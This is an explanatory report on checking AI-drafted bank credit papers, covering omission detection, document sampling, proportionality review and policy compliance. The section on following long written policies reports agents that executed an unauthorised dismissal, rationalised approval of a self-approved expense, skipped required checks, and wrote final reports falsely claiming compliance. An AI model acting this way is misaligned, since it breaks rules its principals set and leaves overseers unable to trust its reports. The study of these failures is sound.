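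Both checks did badly when the fact was missing from its main place in the note but still appeared in another passage. The fact-by-fact check flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single-call check flagged four. The omission can still matter, even though the information is elsewhere in the note, because the remaining passage was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases the researchers built. A committee member who turns straight to the section on risks would not see the haulier's lost customer if it were mentioned only in the company history.

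The fact-by-fact check is also poor at finding statements that should not be in the note. A note can contain every fact on the list and still include an invented statement, so the source checks described earlier are also needed.

#### How far to trust the results

Composo sells tools for evaluating AI, and the researchers designed the fact-by-fact check themselves, so they have an interest in its success. One of them, a physician, also did most of the clinical checking. But they have published the note pairs, the prompts and nearly all the reviewers' judgements, so others can test the claims.

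The test may favour the fact-by-fact check, because the researchers built the notes by listing facts in the same way. To address this, they tried a simple fact-listing method with different prompts, and it distinguished the notes about equally well.

The ordinary reviewers also had no room to reason in the main comparison. When the researchers let one of them reason, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, still below 0.79. A reviewer from a different model family, when it gave a single overall score, found about 20% of the omissions at false-alarm rates under 4%. The exact percentages therefore depend on the model, but both families were much better at finding added or altered content than omissions. This difficulty with omissions may be specific to machines, since physicians in an earlier study caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

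The thresholds did not carry over to real notes. Fox and colleagues took 261 notes from their companion census of three commercial scribes. A panel of AI models had verified an omission in 87 of them, and the census had found nothing wrong with the other 174.

| Check | Constructed notes: omissions found | Constructed notes: false alarms | Real notes: omissions found | Real notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
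| Best ordinary reviewer, one overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact check | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single-call check | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The checks flagged far more real notes than constructed ones, because a constructed note lacks one fact while a real note is usually incomplete in several places. Some flags counted as false alarms may be correct, since the census could have missed omissions. But a hospital that used the single-call check at its published threshold would still see it flag nearly half of the notes in which the census found no problem.

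With a new threshold, the single-call check found 32.2% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The researchers chose this threshold using the same notes they tested it on, so the check might do worse on new ones. A bank using such a check would have to set the threshold on some of its own credit papers and then test it on others.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes and 15% of them contain an omission, close to the share the census found (87 of 565). Suppose also that the hospital runs the single-call check, and that the check performs as it did on the constructed notes.

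| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission | 55 | 95 | 150 |
| Sound notes | 53 | 797 | 850 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the 892 notes that pass, 95 still have an omission. A pass therefore lowers the chance of an omission only from 15% to about 11%, which is too little to justify skipping human review. A flag is more informative, since about half of the flagged notes have an omission.

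The fact-by-fact check would leave omissions in about 12% of the notes that pass. A check with the same false-alarm rate as the single-call check would have to find about 95% of the omissions to lower that to 1%.

### Sampling the documents that a search missed

Sometimes a draft omits a fact because the AI never opened the document that contained it. A large borrower may give its bank thousands of files, and software may select a few hundred for the draft. Lawyers have a similar problem in litigation, where each side must hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read in full. They estimate how many relevant documents a search missed by reading a random sample of those it did not select.

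Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its search flags 10,000, and lawyers who read them find that 8,000 are relevant. They then read a random sample of 1,500 of the remaining 90,000 and find 15 more relevant documents.

- Share of the sample that is relevant: 15 ÷ 1,500 = 1%
- Estimated number missed: 1% of 90,000 = 900
- Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found: 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 900) ≈ 90%

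The 900 is an estimate with a margin of error because it rests on only 15 documents. Lawyers call the unselected documents the "null set", and "elusion" is the share of them that is relevant, according to the court's opinion in eDiscovery Law's *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021).

A party that reports only that 99% of the remaining documents were irrelevant has not shown that its search worked. If the search had found only 800 relevant documents, the same 1% elusion rate would mean that it missed about 900, and recall would be 47%.

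Sampling the null set is most useful when relevant documents are rare. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains that a random sample of the whole collection would then have to be very large to contain enough relevant documents for a useful estimate.

American courts have approved and ordered this kind of testing. In an antitrust case over chicken prices, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert and Maura Grossman, the special master appointed to oversee such matters, issued a detailed search protocol on 3 January 2018. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* says the protocol covers everything from removing duplicates to sampling and recall. The order's text, in CloudNine's *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), requires the parties to cooperate in good faith on recall and validation and to take disagreements to the special master. Grossman later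 offered the protocol as a model in another case, according to eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023).

e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that the plaintiffs in the Rockford case asked for a random sample of the null set, the documents that a keyword search had not returned, and Judge Johnston ordered one. Sidley describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which the null set also included documents that the search had found but the company's reviewers had rejected as irrelevant. A sample from this larger set tests the reviewers' decisions as well as the search.

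A bank could do the same with a borrower's files. If software selected 200 of 3,000 documents for the draft, a reviewer could read a random 300 of the other 2,800 to see whether the software tended to miss material ones. The sample would probably miss a single decisive letter, because it has only about an 11% chance of containing any particular document. It also wouldn't reveal a fact that the AI read but left out, which is probably what happened with note 27 if the AI took its earnings figure from the same accounts.

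### Listing the points before reading the draft

The fact-by-fact check suggests that human reviewers should decide what a document must contain before reading it. A reviewer who starts with a fluent draft is likely to focus on what it covers and may not ask what is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this order only on machines, so its benefit for people is plausible but unproven.

1. **Start with a standing list.** The credit committee agrees on what every paper of this kind must cover, such as major customers, existing debts, legal disputes and events since the accounts closed.
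2. **Add points from the sources.** The reviewer reads the accounts, including the notes, and lists anything about this borrower that would have actual significance in the committee's discussion.
3. **Say what an adequate mention would contain.** Each entry gives the source and the details that the committee needs.
4. **Mark the critical points.** These are the ones without which the committee should not decide.
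5. **Search the draft.** The reviewer records whether each point is present, incomplete or absent, and whether it appears where the committee would look for it.
6. **Return the draft if any critical point is absent or incomplete.** A high overall score does not excuse it.

Step 3 matters because a draft can mention a point and still not give the reader what they need. *Beyond Omission* (2026), which compares AI answers in Bengali and English, gives examples such as a safeguard stated without the condition it depends on. It lists the information each task requires and marks the critical items. Counting only omissions showed no difference between the languages, but two of the three models did worse in Bengali on broader measures.

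The list itself can leave things out, especially if an AI writes it. Chen and colleagues gave models a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in their main series had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging the words one at a time, but only 0.48 when asked to write out all the words that fit. The gap nearly disappeared for a stronger model, GPT-5.1, when it had time to reason. That improvement may not carry over to finding material points, because no simple rule determines what is material.

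An AI can still suggest entries for the list, since a person can easily reject a bad one. The reviewer should write a list first and then use the AI's to extend it, because two lists made separately are less likely to omit the same point. If the draft contains a material point that is on neither list, the reviewer should add it and go back to the sources, much as an auditor revises the materiality threshold when new information appears.

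For the haulier, the reviewer works from the standing list to check whether any customer provides more than 10% of revenue and whether any such contract is ending, and finds both answers in note 27. The new entry reads: "Customer providing 38% of revenue has given notice. The paper should state the customer's share of revenue, the date the work ends, and the effect on earnings and on the debt multiple." The reviewer then searches the draft for the customer's name, the word "notice" and any discussion of major customers, and finds nothing.

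The point is critical because the loan meets the debt cap only if earnings are at least £4.5m. Even if the bank accepted the draft's £4.8m in full, a fall of more than £0.3m, or about 6%, would breach the cap. If earnings fell by 38%, in line with revenue, they would be about £3.0m and the debt would be six times earnings.

The real fall could be smaller if the customer's work was barely profitable, or larger if the company had to keep paying for idle lorries and drivers. The haulier may already have signed a replacement contract. Even then, the paper should mention the notice, because the committee would want to know how firm the new contract is and whether it pays as well.

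## Judging whether a recommendation is proportionate

The haulier's draft credit paper recommends personal guarantees from all four directors and monthly financial reporting. A reviewer who corrected the earnings figure and added the lost customer would still not know whether these terms are too heavy, too light or about right.

Judging a measure is different from judging the document that recommends it, though the two are easy to confuse. The measure should fit the risk it addresses, given the burden it places on the people affected, while the document should give each consideration its due weight. A paper can recommend sensible terms for bad reasons, or discuss every consideration carefully and still recommend something excessive.

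In human rights cases, British judges separate the question of whether a measure is proportionate from the question of whether the decision-maker considered it properly. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions on a businessman, the majority of the UK Supreme Court repeated that a court must decide for itself whether the measure is proportionate, even if the minister thought about it properly. A credit committee needs an answer to both questions.

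The judges also discussed reasons that an official offers only after someone challenges a decision. Such reasons can count, but they call for closer scrutiny. A reviewer should be at least as careful with an AI, which can generate a new justification within seconds of someone pointing out what was wrong with the old one.

### The four-part legal test

The usual British statement of the test comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury banned the whole UK financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. To be proportionate, such a measure has to meet four requirements:

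1. **Important aim:** the aim matters enough to justify limiting a fundamental right.
2. **Rational connection:** the measure can contribute to the aim.
3. **No less intrusive means:** no milder measure would do without unacceptably compromising the aim.
4. **Fair balance:** the benefit to the community justifies the effect on the individual.

The ban was the harshest measure available to the Treasury. As the UK Supreme Court explained, the Treasury could instead have told financial firms to make extra checks on Bank Mellat, monitor its dealings or report on them. The bank estimated that the ban cost it about $25m a year in revenue.

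The court set the ban aside by five votes to four. The majority thought that any international bank risked unknowingly serving a weapons programme, and that the risk was no greater at Bank Mellat than at comparable banks. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* quotes Lord Sumption's reasoning that if milder rules were enough for those banks, nothing explained why Bank Mellat needed a total ban. The minority thought the Treasury had good reasons for not extending the ban to every Iranian bank and deserved wide latitude in such matters.

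Human rights law imposes this test on public authorities. The test doesn't govern a bank negotiating a loan, but a reviewer can still usefully work through its parts in order, because evidence can settle more of the early parts than of the last.

| Part of the test | What evidence can show | What remains a matter of value |
|---|---|---|
| Important aim | Whether the risk exists, and how large it is | How much the aim matters |
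| Rational connection | Whether the measure can reduce the risk | How strong the evidence has to be |
| No less intrusive means | What milder measures would achieve and cost | How much lost protection is acceptable |
| Fair balance | How the measure affects people | Whether the benefit justifies the burden |

Even rational connection involves some judgement. In *Shvidler* the majority accepted a less direct connection because restraining Russia's war in Ukraine was such an important aim. Lord Leggatt, who dissented, wrote that only fair balance is really a judgement of proportionality, and that the other three parts screen out measures without a minimum of rational justification. A reviewer can use those three parts in the same way, rejecting a term without debating its fairness if it does nothing to reduce the risk or a lighter one would work as well.

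### Alexy's weight formula

Fair balance requires comparing things with no common unit, such as a family's security and a bank's losses. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, makes the most serious attempt to formalise the comparison. His rule is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He grades both sides as light, moderate or serious and gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. In its simplest form, the weight formula is:

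> W = I<sub>right</sub> ÷ I<sub>aim</sub>

I<sub>right</sub> is how seriously the measure interferes with someone's right, and I<sub>aim</sub> is how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure. If W is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the measure stands. At exactly 1, the balancing is inconclusive and the legislature's choice stands.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, considered compulsory health warnings on tobacco a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession. The health reasons were weighty, so W is 1 ÷ 4, and the warnings are clearly proportionate.

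To account for uncertainty, the full formula also multiplies each grade by R, the reliability of the factual assumptions on that side. R is 1 if the assumptions are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The formula also includes each principle's general importance, which cancels out when the two principles are equally important.

Alexy applies this to the German ban on cannabis. The ban certainly restricted liberty, so R is 1 on that side. The court thought it only plausible that public health required a ban, so R is 1/2 on the other. Suppose that public health would suffer seriously without the ban, which gives a grade of 4. The result then depends on the grade for the restriction of liberty:

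- Moderate: W = (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1, so the ban stands.
- Serious: W = (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 2, so the ban falls.

Regrading one interference from 2 to 4 reverses the result, even though the drug, the law and the evidence are unchanged. Each grade is double the one below, so a one-grade change can move W from 1/2 to 1, or from 1 to 2, but never from below 1 to above it. The rule for ties therefore matters a great deal in close cases.

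Alexy worked backwards from the court's decision. The court had upheld the ban without grading the restriction, so he inferred that the grade could be no higher than moderate. This shows what the court must have assumed if it reasoned this way, but it cannot test the decision, because he derived the grade from that decision.

### Whether the numbers add anything

Critics say that the numbers only record a judgement somebody has already made. Before Alexy published the formula, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas had argued that balancing has no rational standards, and the jurist Bernhard Schlink had argued that it comes down to subjective evaluation. In *Robert Alexy's balancing*, Peixoto makes a similar complaint that the judge has the power both to find the principles to be weighed and to assign their weights.

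Another objection is mathematical. According to *How to compare the length of lines to the weight of stones*, multiplying and dividing grades makes sense only on a ratio scale, where a serious interference really is four times as great as a light one. A ranking from light to serious does not establish that. In the cannabis case, giving the three grades values of 1, 2 and 3 would preserve the ranking but change the outcome, because a moderate restriction would give W = (2 × 1) ÷ (3 × 1/2), or about 1.33, and the ban would fall.

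Alexy accepts that nobody can measure interferences precisely, but argues that the numbers illustrate the structure of the argument, whose real premises are judgements that people can defend with reasons. His example is a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded the officer DM 12,000. The constitutional court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It graded the harm from "born Murderer" as moderate at most, because the magazine gave many people similar joke names, so damages for it were disproportionate (4 ÷ 2 = 2). It found "cripple" humiliating and the harm serious, so damages for it could stand (4 ÷ 4 = 1).

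Someone could dispute either grade, but they would have to answer the court's reasons. Alexy compares this with logic, where a valid deduction doesn't justify its premises either.

His reply defeats the claim that balancing is arbitrary. It doesn't show that the formula can check a result, since two people who grade differently can both calculate correctly and get different results. A reviewer can still use the grades to locate a disagreement, but if an AI draft includes a numerical proportionality score, the reviewer should ignore the score and ask for the judgements behind it.

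### How far experts disagree

In *Bank Mellat*, a High Court judge and three Court of Appeal judges rejected the bank's argument on proportionality. The bank then won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, although eight of the thirteen judges who considered the argument across the three courts had sided with the Treasury.

The *Shvidler* judges agreed on the test but disagreed just as sharply about the result. In March 2022 the government froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen. It cited his association with Roman Abramovich, a businessman it linked to the Russian state, and his former directorship of a mining company with operations in Russia. Four judges called the question of fair balance "straightforward" and upheld the freeze. Lord Leggatt, on the same evidence, called the government's reasons "flimsy".

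The judges disagreed partly about who should decide. The majority gave ministers wide latitude because they answer to the public for foreign policy and have expert and sometimes secret information. Lord Leggatt thought it was the courts' job to judge the balance between an individual's rights and the public interest. Reviewers in a bank can disagree in the same way when one thinks a term is wrong and another thinks it is for the relationship manager to choose.

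Cases that reach a supreme court are unusually hard, so these votes don't show how often experts disagree about routine decisions. An institution can measure that disagreement with a noise audit, which involves having several professionals judge the same cases independently and comparing their answers. A bank could give five credit officers the same ten old credit papers, with the proposed terms removed, and ask each officer to write down the guarantees they would require.

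The spread of the officers' answers affects what a reviewer can call an error. Suppose the five officers ask a borrower like the haulier for between one and four guarantors. A reviewer's preference for two does not show that the AI's recommendation of four is wrong. If none of the officers asks for more than two, the draft needs a special reason for recommending four. Even close agreement would not prove the officers right, because people trained in the same bank may share a bad habit.

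A reviewer can call a recommendation wrong without such an audit if it depends on a factual error, does nothing to advance its stated aim, is more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, or is one that no competent officer would defend. In the remaining cases, the reviewer should present the disagreement as a choice for whoever is accountable for the loan. The AI's view of the balance deserves no special deference, because ministers received latitude partly on the grounds that they answer for their decisions, and an AI that drafts a credit paper does not.

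### A language model in the judge's place

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested how a model weighs considerations by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial. The experiment varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, which gave four versions of the case.

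Precedent strongly affected the answers of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, but the defendant's portrayal did not. The human judges were more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The article says this could show either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom.

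The result is limited evidence about AI judgement in general because it comes from one case and one model, which newer models have long surpassed. If each human judge saw only one version, about eight judges saw each version.

The experiment also tested legal reasoning in an appeal, where a defendant's likeability should not matter. Proportionality, however, depends partly on how a measure affects people. In *Shvidler*, even the majority, which upheld the sanctions, considered the disruption to the children's schooling. A model that ignores irrelevant sympathy is useful, but one that also ignores relevant hardship would make poor recommendations, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

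A strong attachment to precedent has a similar drawback for a bank. It would make an AI's terms consistent with earlier papers, but the AI might then recommend the usual terms for a borrower with good reason to be treated differently. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner thinks language models are unlikely to replace judges soon.

### Three tests for a recommendation

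The court cases and the experiment suggest three tests that a reviewer can apply without first settling what is fair.

A draft that proposes a burdensome term should name the next lighter one and explain what protection the bank would lose by using it instead. In *Shvidler*, the majority noted that the claimants' lawyers could point to no less intrusive measure that would have worked. A reviewer should not wait for the borrower to suggest a lighter term, because the borrower may never see the credit paper. If the draft names no alternative, the reviewer should propose one and ask for an answer.

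**Comparison with past decisions.** Bank Mellat won because comparable banks faced milder rules. Shvidler argued similarly that the government had not sanctioned other businessmen with equal or greater involvement in Russia, but his argument failed. The majority explained that in *Bank Mellat* the government had treated milder rules as sufficient for the other banks, which was evidence that a ban was unnecessary. Leaving other businessmen alone, it said, was not a milder way of dealing with the same problem, so it was no evidence that a milder measure would work. A reviewer should therefore find out why an earlier loan had lighter terms. The comparison is informative if an officer judged those terms adequate for a similar risk, but not if nobody considered anything stronger.

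The reviewer can change one fact in the file and see whether the AI's recommendation changes, much as the *Judge AI* experiment altered the precedent. A relevant change, such as doubling the borrower's cash, should usually affect the recommendation, while an irrelevant one, such as renaming the company, should not. The AI's answer can vary between runs on the same file, so the reviewer should run each version several times.

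This last test can show that the AI ignored something important or responded to something irrelevant. It can't show that the AI gives a fact the right weight, because a recommendation can change in the right direction but by too much. It also tests the AI's behaviour, not the recommended terms, which may be sensible even if the AI recommends them to everyone.

### The haulier's guarantees and monthly reporting

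Suppose that two of the haulier's four directors own the company. The other two are salaried managers with no shares, one in charge of finance and one of operations. After mortgages, the owners have £2.4m of personal assets between them and the managers have £0.1m. The draft justifies all four guarantees with one sentence: "Guarantees from the full board will protect the bank's position."

The aim is legitimate, since a lender needs some protection against a £12m loss. The milder alternative is to take guarantees only from the owners. This would reduce the assets behind the guarantees by 4%, from £2.5m to £2.4m, and spare two employees the risk of losing their homes.

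On these facts, the managers' guarantees are heavier than they need to be. Besides raising money, the guarantees may make a finance manager whose own savings are at stake more careful to give the bank honest figures. But the bank could address the risk of dishonest figures more directly by reserving the right to have an independent accountant inspect the books.

Past decisions may support this conclusion. Suppose the bank has made ten similar loans and took guarantees only from owners in eight of them. If the officers recorded that the owners' guarantees were enough, the draft has to explain why this borrower is different. Losing the customer makes the loan riskier, but it doesn't make the managers' £0.1m more useful.

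The reviewer then changes the file so that the managers have no assets, and the AI still recommends four guarantees in every run. The amount of protection the guarantees would provide evidently has no effect on whether the AI recommends them. It may be repeating a standard clause.

The owners' guarantees are harder to judge. The owners will keep the profits if the loan goes well, and a guarantee gives them a reason to stay and help if it goes badly. But they could lose their homes because one customer left, and their £2.4m would cover only a fifth of the loan. The bank could cap the guarantees or take security over the lorries instead. Officers who agree on all these facts could still differ on whether the burden is moderate or serious, so the credit committee should decide.

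No guarantee would bring the loan within the debt cap either. If the bank accepts earnings of £4.2m, the cap allows £16.8m of debt, which leaves room for a new loan of up to £10.8m. Lending less would address that problem directly, and the loss of the customer might require an even smaller loan.

The monthly reporting term has the opposite fault. It may be right, but the draft gives no good reason for it. The milder alternative is quarterly reporting. If the customer's work ended in January and each report took a month to prepare, monthly reporting would show the fall in revenue at the end of February, but quarterly reporting would not show it until the end of April. With 38% of revenue about to go, hearing two months earlier could be worth the extra work for the company's finance staff.

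The draft never mentioned the customer, so it could not have included this argument. The reviewer can add the reason and limit the term to the period when it is most useful: "Monthly reporting for twelve months, because a customer providing 38% of revenue is leaving, and quarterly reporting after that."

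## Judging consistency with law, policy and risk appetite

A credit paper with accurate facts and sensible terms can still recommend something that the law or the bank's policy forbids. A solver can check rules written as logic, such as the haulier's debt cap. But laws and policies also require banks to act "fairly", "prudently" or "with reasonable care", and a person has to decide what those words mean in a particular case.

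### Open texture, rules and standards

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly applies to a car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by cases where competent speakers can disagree. He later called this "open texture". Careful drafting can reduce it but can't remove it, because nobody can foresee every case.

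Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that a rule can be hard to apply even when its words are clear. Suppose a working army lorry is to be mounted in the park as a war memorial. The lorry is a vehicle, but if the ban exists to keep the park quiet and safe, that purpose gives little reason to refuse the memorial. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the similar example of an ambulance. A reviewer therefore has to consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording.

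Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles in advance what counts as compliance, while a standard names a quality and leaves whoever applies it to decide what meets it. "Do not drive above 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. A rule can still contain an open-textured word. The bank's 5% limit on transport lending is a rule, but calculating the share requires deciding whether a warehouse company with twelve vans counts as transport.

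Two rules can also conflict. Lawyers usually look at rank first. A statute normally overrides a regulation, a regulation overrides a bank's policy, and a policy approved by the board overrides a department's procedure. Between rules of equal rank, the later usually prevails over the earlier, and the specific over the general. These last two principles can themselves conflict, for example when a new general policy appears to contradict an old exception for farmers. Someone then has to find out whether the board meant to abolish the exception.

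### Reviewing a draft in order

A reviewer can take the legal and policy questions in six steps:

1. **List the authorities that apply.** These are the laws, regulations, supervisory texts and internal policies that govern the decision. The reviewer should make the list before looking at which ones the draft cites. The European Central Bank's guidance on leveraged lending, for example, is addressed to the banks it supervises, so a purely British bank would leave it off.
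2. **Confirm that each one is in force.** A draft can quote last year's lending policy perfectly, and a check against the source would pass the quotation.
3. **Find the exceptions.** They may be in the definitions, a schedule or a separate document.
4. **State the interpretation relied on.** "The loan complies with policy" hides a choice that "we count only audited earnings, plus costs the bank accepts as one-off" makes visible.
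5. **Compare with earlier decisions.** If the committee has always counted earnings in one way, a draft that counts them differently should explain why. An old decision carries less weight if the policy has changed since.
6. **Escalate what remains open.** The reviewer sends the question to whoever has authority to answer it, such as the legal department or the policy's owner, with the competing readings and what each would mean for the loan.

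An AI can help with the first three steps, because a person can check a suggested authority or exception by looking it up. But if the reviewer asks an AI at the fourth step what a word in the policy means, there may be no text that confirms the answer.

### Rewording the question

Some American judges have already asked AI this kind of question. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute about whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that asking this question assumes that it has one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it.

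In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give consistent answers when asked if an insurance policy covers a loss. They used 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts and asked about each one in nine ways. Some versions only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or added a "not". The facts and the contract stayed the same.

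The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 scenarios. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, accounted for five of those nine and reached the same conclusion under at least eight wordings in about half the scenarios. Some wordings are confusing for people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers all agreed only a third of the time. Someone with an interest in the outcome could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer they wanted, which the researchers call "prompt shopping".

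The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who judged the same scenarios. With its best prompt wording, and a cut-off chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, an artist fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered her, but GPT-4's output strongly favoured paying the claim.

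Most of these models were small or old, and they answered without reasoning first. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which GPT-5, when allowed to reason, was relatively robust to rewording but still did not track human judgements well. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which discusses the same follow-up, adds that leading models can still give an implausible answer when they must answer yes or no. With a current model, a reviewer probably has more reason to worry about a stable answer that few people would share than about one that changes with the wording.

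Stability also depends on the kind of question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, each with one right answer fixed by the examiners. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% under each of three sets of instructions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. On these, leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

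The tone of a question can also matter. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal test questions in plain, calm language and then in the language of someone in distress. The change in tone noticeably affected some of the three leading models tested and had almost no effect on others.

A model's verdict may also depend on who argues the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates argued legal disputes before AI judges. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but two law graduates compared the arguments and neither ranked it last. The graduates' judgements are weak evidence, since they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when chance alone would give about 90. Still, a reviewer who wants an AI's opinion on whether a loan complies should give it the policy and the facts without the draft's argument.

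### Evidence that models read contracts well

The best evidence in favour of the models comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026). The researchers took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and described an event that would trigger it. Readers then predicted what the hidden term provided. Because the researchers had the original contracts, they could mark every answer right or wrong.

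Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%. Different models, prompted in different ways, consistently gave the same answer. When the researchers rewrote other parts of a contract to favour the other side, the models' predictions changed accordingly, so the models were using the text and not only their knowledge of typical deals.

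The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% accurate when the parties had chosen something unusual, which was still better than any human group. The unusual terms matter most for a bank, because a bank often writes its own policy to depart from common practice. If most lenders accept adjusted earnings and this bank does not, a model that has to guess may supply the usual definition.

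Predicting what two parties wrote is also easier to grade than deciding a case that nobody considered. Arbel and Hoffman argue that their result probably extends to many terms the parties might have written but didn't. That is plausible for ordinary commercial gaps, but less so for a policy whose drafters disagreed and chose a vague word so that they could all sign it, because they had no shared intention for the model to recover.

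### Following a long written policy

An AI may also fail to apply a clear policy. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HANDBOOK.md*, a study for Surge AI, which supplies data for training AI. They built 65 office tasks in fields such as finance, insurance and human resources. In each task, they put an AI agent in a simulated company with files, email and other services, and told it to follow a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. They changed names, thresholds and procedures from task to task, so the agent had to read the handbook it was given.

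Programs then checked the results against 824 criteria, about 13 per task, each requiring or prohibiting an action. An agent passed a trial only if it met every criterion for that task. The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials, and most of the leading configurations passed fewer than 25%. Allowing one failed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores, raising Claude Opus 4.8 from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion often involved an approval or a reason to stop, which a bank could not treat as minor.

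The researchers read the failed attempts and found four common patterns:

- **A request overrode the policy.** One handbook required written authorisation from either of two named people before a dismissal. A vice-president who was neither of them ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined, and in one it had searched for the authorisation and noted that none existed.
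- **The agent made the check and ignored the result.** Expenses above $5,000 needed a manager's approval. An analyst had approved their own $7,500 item. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, talked itself into believing that the analyst was the financial controller, and cleared the item.
- **The agent skipped the check.** A pharmacy required laboratory results from the past six months. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request with a result that was one day too old, without opening the file.
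- **The final report claimed compliance anyway.** Agents often cited the very sections they had broken.

If the AI drafting a credit paper writes a statement such as "this proposal complies with sections 3 to 7 of the lending policy", the statement is very weak evidence of compliance. The reviewer should instead ask for the fact that satisfies each section and check it.

In one of these tasks, the handbook's author had amended it by email, and the person making the request told the agent to follow the amendment. The vice-president's order was also a recent email about a matter the handbook covered, so an agent can tell the two apart only by checking who has the authority to change the rule.

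The scores may understate current ability. The top score rose from about 22% to 36% between June and July 2026, and newer models have appeared since. A badly written policy can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) is about this problem. Panavas and colleagues tried to avoid it by revising any criterion that a correct reading of the handbook could not satisfy.

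### Risk capacity, appetite and limits

A bank's risk appetite is harder to apply than a handbook because much of it concerns the whole portfolio. The standard terms come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the invented bank.

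| Term | Meaning | The haulier's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity | The most risk the bank could take before breaching its capital, liquidity or other obligations | It could lose £400m |
| Risk appetite | The level and types of risk it is willing to take within that capacity | It is willing to lose £150m in a bad year |
| Risk appetite statement | The written version, in numbers and words | "We want less low-margin transport lending" |
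| Risk limit | A measure that allocates the appetite to a business line, sector or other category | Transport may be at most 5% of the loan book |
| Risk profile | The bank's exposures at a given time | Transport is 4.7% of the loan book |

The Financial Stability Board wants limits to be measurable and not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". A program can check the 5% limit using only a list of loans, their sectors and the threshold.

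The statement about low-margin lending is much harder for a program to check, because "less" doesn't specify an amount, a starting point or a deadline. The statement also describes a direction for the portfolio, so no single loan can satisfy or breach it. A program could flag every low-margin transport loan, but it could not determine which deserved an exception.

Banks have struggled to connect the two levels. PwC (2017) reports a survey that found "markedly divergent" practice in putting risk appetite frameworks into operation and linking them to other business processes.

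### How a portfolio drifts while every paper complies

The bank's transport lending now stands at £282m (4.7%) against a limit of £300m, and the haulier's loan would take it to £294m (4.9%).

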